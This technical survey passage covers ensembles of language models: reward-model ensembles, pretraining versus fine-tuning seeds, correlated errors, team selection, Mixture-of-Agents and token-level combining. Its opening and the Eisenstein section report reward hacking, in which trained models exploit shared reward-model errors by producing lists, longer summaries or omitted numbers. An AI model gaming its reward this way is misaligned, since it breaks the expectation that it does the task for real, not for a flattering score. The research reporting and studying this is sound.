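Either use can produce a shift, because the selected or newly written answers may be quite different from those in the training pairs. If a reward model wrongly favours some feature, such as length, optimisation will exploit that error, a problem known as reward hacking. An ensemble could prevent this if its members had different errors, or at least help detect it if they disagreed.

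Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found little useful disagreement among ensemble members fine-tuned from one base model. Each member was trained to judge summaries, with a new random final layer and its own half of the training data. Gleave and Irving then used the members' disagreement to choose which examples people should label next, a method called active learning. After 4,096 labelled comparisons, this was no better than choosing examples at random.

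To find out why, they trained a model on all the human judgements and treated its predictions as the truth. They then compared an ensemble's disagreement on each example with its actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with 3 members and reached at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. They tested the ensemble's estimates of uncertainty, but not whether its combined judgements were more accurate than one model's.

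Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested the suspicion in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion weights. The runs at each size differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging replies from an AI assistant, and judging whether a summary agrees with its source.

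On data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often chose different summaries when picking the best of many new ones. With 16 candidates, two of the largest models chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 40% of the time if they didn't. With 64 candidates, these figures fell to 43% and 26%.

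Reward models from the same pretraining run also tended to overrate the same outputs. Other models from the same run gave a reward model's top-scoring output a somewhat lower score than it did, and models from different runs scored it lower still. This gap did not disappear in larger models.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five models, either from one pretraining run with five fine-tuning seeds or from five pretraining runs. The second kind is strictly a heterogeneous ensemble because each pretraining run produces a separate base model, but its members differ only by chance. The table shows how often the answer with the highest average score, out of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies, beat an ordinary answer from the same language model. A larger T5 reward model judged the comparisons.

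| Task and size of reward model | Average single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
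| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed scored 1.4 to 2.6 points higher than the average single model. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining seed scored another 1.1 to 3.6 points higher. On assistant replies, more than half of the total gain came from varying the fine-tuning seed, so fine-tuning one base model with different seeds gives limited but useful variety.

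The judge was trained on the same human preferences as the members, so it might share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest models with a different judge, Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those preferences. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single models. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds were significantly better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds for summaries, but not for assistant replies.

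The differences were larger when the reward models were used to train a language model rather than to choose among its answers. With the smallest reward models and a weak penalty for drifting from the original language model, the judge gave the trained assistant an average score of −0.35 with a single reward model, 0.04 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds, and 1.22 with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. On the task of keeping summaries faithful to their source, however, both kinds of ensemble helped only slightly, and about equally. All the reward models gave higher scores to short summaries, which leave less room for factual errors.

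Other errors also survived in ensembles whose members were pretrained with different seeds. In the human data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies were lists. After training with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages, and models trained to summarize accurately left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores could not remove them, and disagreement between members could not reveal them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

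### What the pretraining seed decides

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) measures how far the pretraining seed determines the result of fine-tuning, in a much smaller setting. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models that differed only in their seed. They used statements about 5,175 cities as training text, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so a model could learn the cities' locations only from these statements.

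Fine-tuning taught the models a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The out-of-distribution questions mixed cities from the two groups. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, and half of the models reached at least 89% accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, where chance is 6%. Of the 278 models, 216 scored 20.5% or less, which Yang and Park treat as no real generalisation. Choosing a model by its loss would not have helped, since only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the best 15 on mixed questions, about as many as a random choice would give.

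They then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each, changing only the data order. The figures show accuracy on mixed questions.

| Pretrained model | Lowest seed | Median | Highest seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top group | 34% | 39% | 45% |
| Second group | 32% | 34% | 36% |
| Borderline, first | 17% | 23% | 35% |
| Borderline, second | 14% | 23% | 31% |
| Borderline, third | 9% | 13% | 31% |
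| Poor, first | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| Poor, second | 7% | 8% | 10% |

The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance among these results. That share is probably higher than it would be for a typical set of models, because Yang and Park picked the seven models to cover the whole range. In a second experiment with 43 randomly chosen models and 10 fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%.

The cause seems to be the internal representation of the cities that a model forms during pretraining. Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate a good model's representation, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The poor models' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%. When they imitated only the good model's outputs, their accuracy stayed near chance.

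The experiment used a synthetic task and tested no ensembles, so any implications for ensembles are inferred. If a base model lacks the features that a new kind of data requires, all its fine-tuned versions will probably fail on that data. This is consistent with Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, in which ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds had an advantage. But using several pretraining runs would not guarantee success. Only 15 of the 278 models scored 30% or more, so about three quarters of random five-member ensembles would contain none of them, and averaging would then combine mostly wrong answers.

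The fine-tuning seed had a larger effect on McCoy and colleagues' BERT models, which shared one pretrained checkpoint but scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on sentences with subject and object swapped. The X-ray adapters also varied by 40 points on the new source. One possible explanation is that these base models resembled Yang and Park's borderline cases, with features that supported both a shortcut and a better solution, so chance during fine-tuning could determine which one a model learned.

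## Ensembles built from different base models

An ensemble built from different base models can use features that one of those models lacks. However, its members can differ widely in quality, and models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Most of the recent studies test general-purpose models that are prompted rather than fine-tuned on the task, so their results apply only indirectly to ensembles of fine-tuned classifiers.

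### What base models add and what they share

Base models differ in architecture, pretraining data, tokenizer and size. The architecture determines, for example, whether a model uses the words on both sides of each position, as RoBERTa does, or only the earlier ones, as Llama does. The pretraining data may cover different languages and subjects. The tokenizer splits text into words and pieces of words, called tokens, and two tokenizers may split an odd spelling in a tweet differently. Larger models generally retain more facts and rare patterns.

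Models of similar size can have very different strengths. In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using only prompts. InternLM3 answered 84.1% of a set of Chinese exam questions correctly, compared with 54.2% for Nemotron-Nano. But Nemotron-Nano did better on algebra word problems, scoring 45.3% to InternLM3's 32.1%.

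The models mostly have web text in common. *RAL2M* traces much of the dependence between language models to overlapping pretraining data. If a misconception is common online, models from several companies may all have learned it. Fine-tuning on the same training set adds another source of dependence. If shared words predict the label in that set, BERT and Llama can both learn the shortcut, because changing the base model doesn't change the data.

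### Correlated errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used stored answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, and did no fine-tuning.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 71 | 349 |
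| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Rate if wrong answers were random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

When two members of a three-member vote are wrong and the third is right, the two wrong members choose the same answer and win the vote 60% of the time, at Helm's average rate. If wrong answers were random, they would win only a third of the time.

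Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different developers. On Helm, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by 2.2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared architecture raised agreement more (7.6 points) than high accuracy did (5.0 points). Models from different companies may also be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

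Some of this agreement probably has causes other than shared training. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, and some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two accurate models will often give the same answer to a mislabeled question and both be marked wrong. Mislabeled questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors, which may explain part of the link between accuracy and correlation.

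### When weaker members outvote a strong one

Correlation does the most damage when the strongest member is in the minority. Suppose three members answer a yes-or-no question and are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 82.6% of the time. Now let the errors of the two weaker members have correlation r, while the strongest member's errors stay independent of theirs. The vote's accuracy becomes

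82.6% − 12.6% × r.

Once r exceeds about 0.21, the strongest member alone is more accurate than the vote. The vote is right 76.3% of the time at r = 0.5. At r = 1, the two weaker members always vote together, so the vote is right only 70% of the time.

In *RAL2M*, a majority vote was less accurate than the best single model. The researchers prompted five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge whether a stored answer matched a customer's question. Half of the questions had a matching answer. The best judge, chosen on the test data, was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the majority vote. When the researchers added the judges in random order, the vote of the first three was right only 48.4% of the time and accepted 87.2% of the mismatched answers.

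Gemma's and Qwen's judgments had a correlation of 0.51, while Mistral's correlation with any other model was at most 0.10. But Mistral was right only 43.3% of the time, so its independence did little to improve a vote. At least one judge was right on 98.5% of the questions. An aggregator that used the question as well as the votes reached 70.7% after training on about 57,000 labelled examples. When trained on a tenth as many, it scored 56.5%, below the plain vote.

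### Choosing models by how they differ

Teng and colleagues looked for teams of three that were accurate but made different mistakes. Each of their 11 models gave a probability to every answer option, and they used up to 1,068 labelled questions per dataset to measure accuracy and similarity. They measured the similarity of two models' errors with Yule's Q:

Q = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / (n₁₁n₀₀ + n₁₀n₀₁).

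Here n₁₁ is the number of questions both models get right, n₀₀ is the number both get wrong, and the other two count the questions only one gets right. If two models are both right on 60 of 100 questions, both wrong on 20, and each alone is right on 10, then Q is 0.85, compared with 0 if their errors were independent.

Their selection score for a team is

z(average accuracy) + 0.13 × z(1 − average Q) + 0.05 × z(average divergence).

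Divergence measures how much two models' probabilities over the options differ, from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. The function z puts the three quantities on a common scale by expressing each as a number of standard errors from the pool's average. Accuracy dominates because the other two weights are small.

Divergence matters because averaging can correct members that favour different wrong answers, as with the brown dog on grass. Teng and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with three members and four options, where a member that is wrong still gives the correct answer a high probability. For example, it might give 0.44 to the correct answer, 0.46 to a wrong one and 0.05 to each of the others. If all three members are wrong but only two favour the same answer, the correct answer averages 0.44 and the most probable wrong answer 0.32, so the ensemble is right.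 In this simplified case, averaging fails only if all three members favour the same wrong answer.

The table compares the selected teams with several alternatives on seven main datasets and six held-out ones. For stacking, Teng and colleagues trained a linear combiner on labelled questions from the same dataset.

| Average accuracy | Main, averaging | Main, stacking | Held-out, averaging | Held-out, stacking |
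| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three random models | 70.0% | 71.9% | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Three most accurate models | 74.8% | 74.7% | 64.9% | 66.4% |
| Greedy selection | 74.0% | 74.7% | 65.6% | 66.2% |
| Selection by accuracy and difference | 75.5% | 75.5% | 65.0% | 66.7% |

Voting over three samples from the model that was most accurate on the labelled questions gave 71.9% on the main datasets and 64.5% on the held-out ones. Picking the best model for each dataset in hindsight, with one answer per question, would have given 72.6% and 64.5%.

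With stacking, choosing models for their differences as well as their accuracy scored 0.8 points higher on the main datasets than choosing by accuracy alone (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.16). Both methods chose the same models on four datasets, so the whole gain came from the other three. On two of those, considering differences led to replacing InternLM3 with GLM-4, which was less accurate but made more distinctive errors. On the held-out datasets, the gain was only 0.3 points with stacking and 0.1 with averaging. Greedy selection did 0.6 points better there with averaging, and 1.1 points better when the ensemble multiplied its members' probabilities instead.

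The held-out test is also less demanding than it sounds, because Teng and colleagues used labelled questions from the held-out datasets to measure each model's accuracy and to train the combiner. Only the measures of similarity came from the main datasets. They did not test a team chosen entirely on one group of datasets and used on another, which is what someone without labels for the new data would have to rely on.

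On the Chinese exam questions, one of the held-out datasets, the other models outvoted InternLM3. Averaging the three most accurate models gave 80.2%, nearly 4 points below InternLM3 alone. The linear combiner, which could give InternLM3 more influence, reached 86.0%.

### Grouping models by their answers

Cohen, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *DFPE*, also used prompted models without fine-tuning, ten open ones with up to 9 billion weights. Their method, Diverse Fingerprint Ensemble, chooses members separately for each exam subject:

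1. Each model answers a set of labelled validation questions. A separate program turns the text of each answer into a list of 384 numbers, and the average of these lists is the model's fingerprint.
2. A clustering algorithm groups models with similar fingerprints.
3. The method removes models whose accuracy falls below a threshold, set at the 5th percentile of the pool in the main version.
4. It keeps the most accurate remaining model from each group.
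5. The chosen models vote, with weights proportional to e^(5 × accuracy). A model with 80% accuracy gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 60%.

| Benchmark | Best single model, chosen on test data | Majority vote | Accuracy-weighted vote | DFPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 70.8% | 72.4% | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| AGIEval (standardised exams) | 50.2% | 48.4% | 51.1% | 54.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 54.3% | 55.7% | 58.2% | 71.4% |

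On MMLU, most of the gain over the best model came from weighted voting, and DFPE added a further 0.4 points. DFPE's accuracy fell to 72.4% without the clustering and to 72.8% without the filter. The 17-point gain on MMLU-Pro is much harder to explain. The most accurate version of DFPE kept an average of nine of the ten models on MMLU, and its weights favour strong models only moderately, so it should behave much like a weighted vote. Cohen and colleagues do not report what each step contributed on MMLU-Pro.

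To choose its members, DFPE needs questions with known answers from every subject it will be used on, so these results don't test that choice out of distribution. Cohen and colleagues suggest grouping questions automatically when no subject labels exist, but this still requires questions with known answers that are similar to the new ones.

### Domain experts of different sizes

In *HDEE*, Ersoy, Kolehmainen and Andrade (2025) tested ensembles on domains that no member had trained on. They trained the members further on text from particular domains, without labelled tasks, and measured the ensemble's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

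Each ensemble had one expert trained on scientific papers, one on Wikipedia, and one on easier text such as children's stories. In one version, all three experts had the same size and number of training steps. In another, the science expert was larger and the expert on easier text was smaller. In a third, the sizes were equal, but the science expert got more training and the expert on easier text got less. Only the version with varied sizes used several base models, and even those shared an architecture, a tokenizer and a pretraining corpus.

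The ensemble averages the experts' next-token probabilities, with weights proportional to the probability each expert gave to the text so far. The weights can quickly become very uneven. If one expert gives each token 5% more probability than another, its weight after 100 tokens is about 130 times as large.

The largest models had about 90 to 135 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The table compares their perplexity on the 12 unseen domains with that of the ensemble whose members had equal sizes and equal training.

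| Version | Lower | Equal | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied sizes | 3 domains | 6 domains | 3 domains |
| Varied training | 5 domains | 7 domains | 0 domains |

Varying the model sizes had no consistent benefit. It lowered perplexity from 29.3 to 28.7 on posts from Hacker News, a technology forum, but raised it from 59.5 to 61.2 on general web pages. It also did worse on statistics papers, but that result may be a misprint, because the reported difference is far larger than with the smaller models. Varying the training helped more reliably, though most of the improvements were below 1%.

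Ersoy and colleagues report that varied ensembles had the lowest perplexity on 20 of 21 domains, nine of them seen in training. That count includes ties and uses the better of the two varied versions for each domain. The four unseen Wikipedia domains were all ties, because the same Wikipedia expert dominated every ensemble. The experiment didn't compare the ensembles with a single model trained on all the domains, so it can't show whether they beat plain training.

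### One strong model or a mixture

Repeated answers from a single strong model are a hard baseline for any mixed ensemble to beat. The debate about this baseline began with *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In this method, several prompted models answer a question, and further models read all the answers and write improved ones. A mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following test, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

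In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025; not the StackingNet team) asked whether Mixture-of-Agents' gains came from mixing different models. Their method, Self-MoA, takes all the answers from the strongest model. The answers differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. Another model then combines them as before. Neither method involved fine-tuning on the test tasks.

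Self-MoA, which combines six answers from the strongest model, scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, while a mixture of one answer from each of six models scored 59.1%. The strongest model scored 53.1% alone and the other five scored between 25.4% and 43.9%, so the mixture replaced most of the strongest model's answers with much worse ones.

Li and colleagues then used a general model, a programming model and a mathematics model. They tried 13 mixtures of six answers, and the general model combined the answers in each mixture.

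| | MMLU | Program behaviour | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single model | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six answers from the best model | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |

Li and colleagues chose the best model for each task from its test results. A system that can't tell which task a question comes from has to use the same model for all of them. The programming model was the best on average, and six answers from it scored 59.7% across the three tasks, compared with 60.0% for the best mixture. With 13 mixtures tested, the best one could easily lead by 0.3 points by chance.

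They also used about 70 mixtures per task to estimate the effects of quality (the models' average accuracy) and diversity (the effective number of different answers). Increasing quality by one standard deviation raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.7 points, while the same increase in diversity raised it by 1.4 to 2.8 points. More varied answers therefore help, but not if they come from much weaker models.

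Mixing answers from two equally good models didn't always beat using just one of them. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66% on MMLU. Combining six answers from Llama gave 71.3%, six from Qwen gave 69.0%, and three from each gave 70.7%. In another test, the system started with 30 combined answers from Qwen. Adding Llama's answers raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding answers from a model 5 points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

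Several later studies support mixing models. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) compares prompted models on formal logic, with 2 to 16 answers per question. The mixture beat the best single model with the same number of answers, even when that model received varied prompts. Teng and colleagues compared teams of models with three samples from the best model, using averaging in each case. Their selected teams beat the three samples by 3.5 points on their main datasets, but three random models did 2 points worse than the samples. Cohen and colleagues report 73.5% for DFPE on MMLU and 69.1% for Self-MoA, but this is a weak test of Self-MoA because the best single model in their pool scored 70.8% without repeated sampling.

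The results are mostly consistent once we account for the quality of the members. Repeated sampling does better when one model is clearly the strongest and the user knows which one. A mixture can do better when its members are similarly accurate but fail on different questions, and the aggregator suits them.

Repeated sampling also can't correct a model's systematic errors, but another base model might get those questions right. It may be unclear which model to sample on new, unlabelled data. In Teng and colleagues' pool, Qwen3 had the highest average on both the main and the held-out datasets, so choosing it based on the main datasets would have worked well overall. But it scored 9 points below InternLM3 on the Chinese exam questions.

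### Combining models token by token

Classifiers with the same labels are easy to combine, even if their tokenizers differ. Averaging next-token probabilities is harder when each model has its own vocabulary, because one might split a word into two tokens and another into three. The ensemble then needs a table that matches each token in one vocabulary to a token in the other, and a single bad match can make a word come out wrong.

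Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, describe such a failure. Two models were answering a question about the adrenal gland and had written "epineph", the start of "epinephrine". One model's next token was "rine", which the other model's vocabulary lacked. The table linked "rine" to an "r" with a space before it, which starts a new word. The combined probabilities then favoured that token over the plain "r" that would have continued the word correctly.

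Their method, CORE, reduces the influence of tokens on which the models disagree strongly. One model serves as the main model, and the others' probabilities are translated into its vocabulary. For each token v, CORE multiplies another model's translated probability p(v) by

exp(−|p(v) − p*(v)| / 0.5),

where p*(v) is the average over all the models. Suppose there are two models. If the main model gives a token 0.80 and the other gives it 0.90, the multiplier is 0.90. If a bad match gives a token 0.90 from the other model and 0 from the main one, the multiplier is 0.41. CORE also gives more weight to models that are confident and agree with the average.

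Zeng and colleagues tested CORE with five prompted models on six benchmarks, again without fine-tuning. For each benchmark, they combined the three models that had scored highest on it. The table shows average scores for four ways of matching tokens.

| Matching method | Without CORE | With CORE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MINED, by similar spelling | 59.1 | 65.5 |
| UNITE, by the start of the token | 63.0 | 65.7 |
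| GAC, with a merged vocabulary | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| EVA, with a learned match | 65.2 | 65.8 |

Choosing the best single model for each benchmark from these same scores would have given an average of 65.3. All four ensembles averaged less than this without CORE and at most half a point more with it. CORE mainly kept ensembling from lowering scores. On a set of trivia questions, for example, the MINED ensemble scored 59.6 without CORE and 72.9 with it, while the best single model scored 72.1. On MMLU, every ensemble scored below the best single model, with or without CORE.

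None of these tests isolates the effect of a shift in the data, and under such a shift the filter could do harm. It can't distinguish a bad match from a correct answer that only one model gives, so it would also reduce the influence of a model whose pretraining happened to cover the new subject. In *Mixture of Thoughts*, Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues (2025) avoid matching vocabularies by combining different models' internal representations. They report higher accuracy than the best single model, and tested the method on in-distribution and out-of-distribution tasks.

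An ensemble's accuracy also depends on how it chooses a token from the averaged probabilities. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) points out that drawing a token at random from the average is equivalent to picking one model at random and drawing from its probabilities. The ensemble then needs about as much computation as one model. But if the answer is a single token, random drawing also removes the ensemble's gain in accuracy over its average member. If three models give the correct token probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45, random drawing selects it 60% of the time, which is the average of the three. Always taking the token with the highest average probability would select it every time.

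## Hybrid ensembles and direct comparisons of the three kinds

Fine-tuning five base models with three seeds each gives a hybrid pool of 15 members, which contains near-duplicates as well as more distinct models. An aggregator for such a pool has to use the variety between base models without counting the same errors several times.

The variance formula for averaged errors shows how much each kind of variety adds. Suppose there are L base models with M variants each, and every member's errors have variance s². Let the correlation be r₁ between two variants of one base model and r₂ between members from different base models. The variance of the averaged error is then

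s² × [r₂ + (r₁ − r₂)/L + (1 − r₁)/(LM)].

Extra variants shrink only the last term, and extra base models shrink the last two. With invented correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, the results are:

| Ensemble | Variance as a share of s² |
| --- | --- |
| One base model, 15 seeds | 0.81 |
| Five base models, one seed each | 0.60 |
| Five base models, three seeds each | 0.57 |
| 15 base models, one seed each | 0.53 |

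Using three seeds per model instead of one triples the compute needed to run the five-model ensemble and barely lowers its variance. The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate, which is rarely true of a mixed pool.

A majority vote also favors the base model with the most variants. If a pool holds seven versions of RoBERTa and one each of BART, T5 and ELECTRA, the vote nearly always returns RoBERTa's answer. Averaging the predictions of the seven versions first, and then averaging across the four base models, gives each base model the same influence.

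A linear combiner can learn to discount duplicates, but its weights are poorly determined when members are nearly identical. If two members give the same probabilities on all the labelled examples, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit exactly as well as weights of 3 and −2. If the members then give probabilities of 0.80 and 0.70 on a new text, the first pair of weights produces 0.75 and the second produces 1.00. Penalising large weights during training favours the first pair. The choice of weights matters on shifted data because members that were nearly identical on familiar examples can diverge there, as McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs did.

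### Fifteen seeds or five base models

Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Fano's Inequality in Ensemble Learning*, come closest to directly comparing pools of fine-tuned models. They built 15-member ensembles in four ways and tested them on eight classification tasks, including natural language inference and sentiment analysis. Their mixed pool had three versions each of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, ALBERT and BART, which makes it a hybrid, although they call it heterogeneous. The other pools used only the base model that did best on the task, either RoBERTa or ELECTRA.

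The baseline was that base model fine-tuned once, which had an average error rate of 15.5%. The last two columns show the share of the baseline's errors that each ensemble removed.

| How the members differ | Average member's error rate | Majority vote | Logistic combiner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperparameters | 17.3% | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| Training sample (bagging) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning seed | 15.5% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
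| Base model and seed (hybrid) | 18.1% | 6.5% | 11.9% |

The hybrid was the worst ensemble when its models voted and the best when a logistic combiner merged their predictions. The logistic combiner lowered the error rate to about 13.7% for the hybrid and 13.9% for the seed ensemble, a small difference. With two more complex combiners, a support vector machine and a random forest, the hybrid's lead was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

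Morishita and colleagues explain the reversal with an information-theoretic formula:

ensemble strength = relevance − redundancy − combination loss.

Relevance is the sum of the information that each member's answer carries about the correct label. Redundancy is the part of that sum that the members duplicate. Combination loss is the information lost when the aggregator reduces all the answers to one, for example when incorrect members outvote a correct minority.

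Relevance minus redundancy was 16.1 per member for the hybrid and 15.1 for the seed ensemble, on a scale where the single model's strength is 100. So the hybrid's members jointly carried slightly more information about the label, even though they were less accurate individually. But voting lost 9.2 per member for the hybrid and 7.8 for the seed ensemble. The logistic combiner reduced the hybrid's loss to 8.7 and left the seed ensemble's loss about the same.

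A combiner can learn useful weights for the hybrid because its members differ in quality. It gave RoBERTa, whose average error rate was 15.1%, a weight of 0.49, and ALBERT, whose rate was 20.4%, a weight of 0.21. Fifteen seeds of one model are about equally good, so weighting them differently gains little.

All eight tasks used test data from the same source as the training data, so the results don't show how well the learned weights would work under a distribution shift. The seed ensemble depends much less on those weights.

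### The 2024 metadataset

Pineda Arango and colleagues built a larger hybrid, a pool of stored text classifiers that they call a metadataset. They fine-tuned GPT-2, BERT-large, BART-large, ALBERT-large and T5-large with LoRA, using five learning rates and five adapter ranks, for up to 125 models per dataset. The six datasets cover film reviews (IMDb and SST-2), tweets, news topics, encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) and natural language inference (SetFit's version of MNLI). They ran the fine-tuning twice, once with all the training data and once with 10% of it. The metadataset holds predictions from 1,134 fine-tuned models and took about 3,800 GPU hours to build.

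Many of these models are probably near-duplicates, because the adapter rank had little effect on accuracy. The learning rate and the base model mattered much more.

The table gives error rates after training on all the data. The single model is the one with the best validation score. "Top five" averages the five models with the best validation scores, and greedy selection adds a model up to 50 times.

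| Dataset | Best single model | Top five | Greedy selection | Average of the whole pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DBpedia | 0.77% | 0.76% | 0.75% | 0.87% |
| News | 4.62% | 4.55% | 4.59% | 5.33% |
| SetFit | 18.98% | 18.46% | 18.43% | 18.96% |
| SST-2 | 3.96% | 3.59% | 3.76% | 4.44% |
| Tweets | 20.12% | 19.21% | 18.72% | 18.89% |
| IMDb | 3.62% | 3.28% | 3.21% | 3.92% |

Greedy selection had a lower error rate than the single model on every dataset, but the difference exceeded 0.6 percentage points only on tweets, where it was 1.4 points. Log loss fell much more, by 23% to 43%. Picking the base model in hindsight would have narrowed the difference on tweets to 1.0 points, since T5 had an error rate of 19.72% there.

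Averaging members without checking them is risky in a pool like this. On DBpedia with 10% of the training data, averaging five randomly chosen models gave an error rate of 31.6%, compared with 0.85% for the best single model. Some of the five had probably failed to train, perhaps because of a high learning rate. Averaging 50 randomly chosen models gave an error rate of 0.82%.

Some pools in the metadataset are not hybrids. For DBpedia and SetFit with all the training data, each pool has only 25 models, all versions of GPT-2, so the gains on those two datasets come from hyperparameters alone. The lack of other base models also explains why the best single model on SetFit had a higher error rate after training on all the data (19.0%) than after training on a tenth of it (13.4%). The pool for the smaller training set included BART, and changing the base model helped more here than having ten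 times as many labelled examples.

Pineda Arango and colleagues report that ensembles trained on 10% of the data sometimes beat the best single model trained on all of it. Measured by error rate, this happened on two datasets, SetFit and DBpedia. The SetFit result is explained by BART's absence, and the margin on DBpedia is 0.01 points.

None of the tests was out-of-distribution. IMDb and SST-2 are both sets of film reviews, so classifiers trained on one could be tested on the other, but this would mean running the models again because the metadataset stores each model's predictions only for the dataset it was trained on. The base models also date from 2018 and 2019. A recent model that gains little from fine-tuning, like the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in Saeed and colleagues' tests, may produce variants that are even more alike.

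### Mixing kinds of adaptation

Members can also differ in how far fine-tuning moves them from the base model. *Ensembles and Cocktails* (2021) combines one fully fine-tuned model with one tuned by a lightweight method for text generation. Besides LoRA, lightweight methods include prefix-tuning, which learns only vectors that the model processes as if they came before the input. Earlier work found that full fine-tuning could do better on familiar data and lightweight fine-tuning on unfamiliar data.

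The ensemble matched the better of its two members both in and out of distribution. It therefore did as well as plain full fine-tuning in distribution and better out of distribution, while it did as well as the lightweight model out of distribution and better in distribution. This is a weaker result than beating both members, but it is useful to someone who doesn't know which kind of data the model will receive.

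The paper also gets a similar result from one model. Its "cocktail" method fully fine-tunes a model while also training it to imitate the lightweight model's outputs (distillation). The imitation uses only in-distribution data, and the paper offers a theoretical account, for multi-class logistic regression, of how this can still transfer out-of-distribution behaviour. If distillation works this well, much of the benefit doesn't require running two models.

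The ensemble depends on its lightweight member being more robust. Vongpaseut, Lumbreras and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Generalization Property of Prefix-based Methods for Data-to-text Generation* that prefix-tuning can get worse as inputs move away from the training domain, and that its benefits depend on the task and model size. In Yang and colleagues' Llama-2 experiments, the method that stayed closer to the base model helped with generation but hurt classification. An ensemble of full and lightweight classifiers might therefore have no robust member.

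A general language model not trained on the task could also be paired with a fine-tuned one. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Now, Fine-Tuning for Later*, studied data drift, in which incoming data keep changing. In their setup, experts labeled new examples as they arrived, and a compact model trained on them through active learning. On five legal and biomedical datasets, the large language model did better at the start and just after a change, when labels were scarce. The compact model overtook it as labels accumulated.

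The system combines a compact model and a language model, with a switch designed to assign each prediction to whichever is currently better. In simulated drift on two mental-health datasets, the switch selected the better model 96% to 98% of the time, and the system consistently beat either model alone.

A switch can beat both models over a whole period without combining their answers. Suppose the language model is right 70% of the time throughout the period, while the compact model is right 60% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second. Each model averages 70%, and a perfect switch would average 75%. But at any given moment, the switch can't correct the better model's mistakes, whereas averaging the two models' answers sometimes can.

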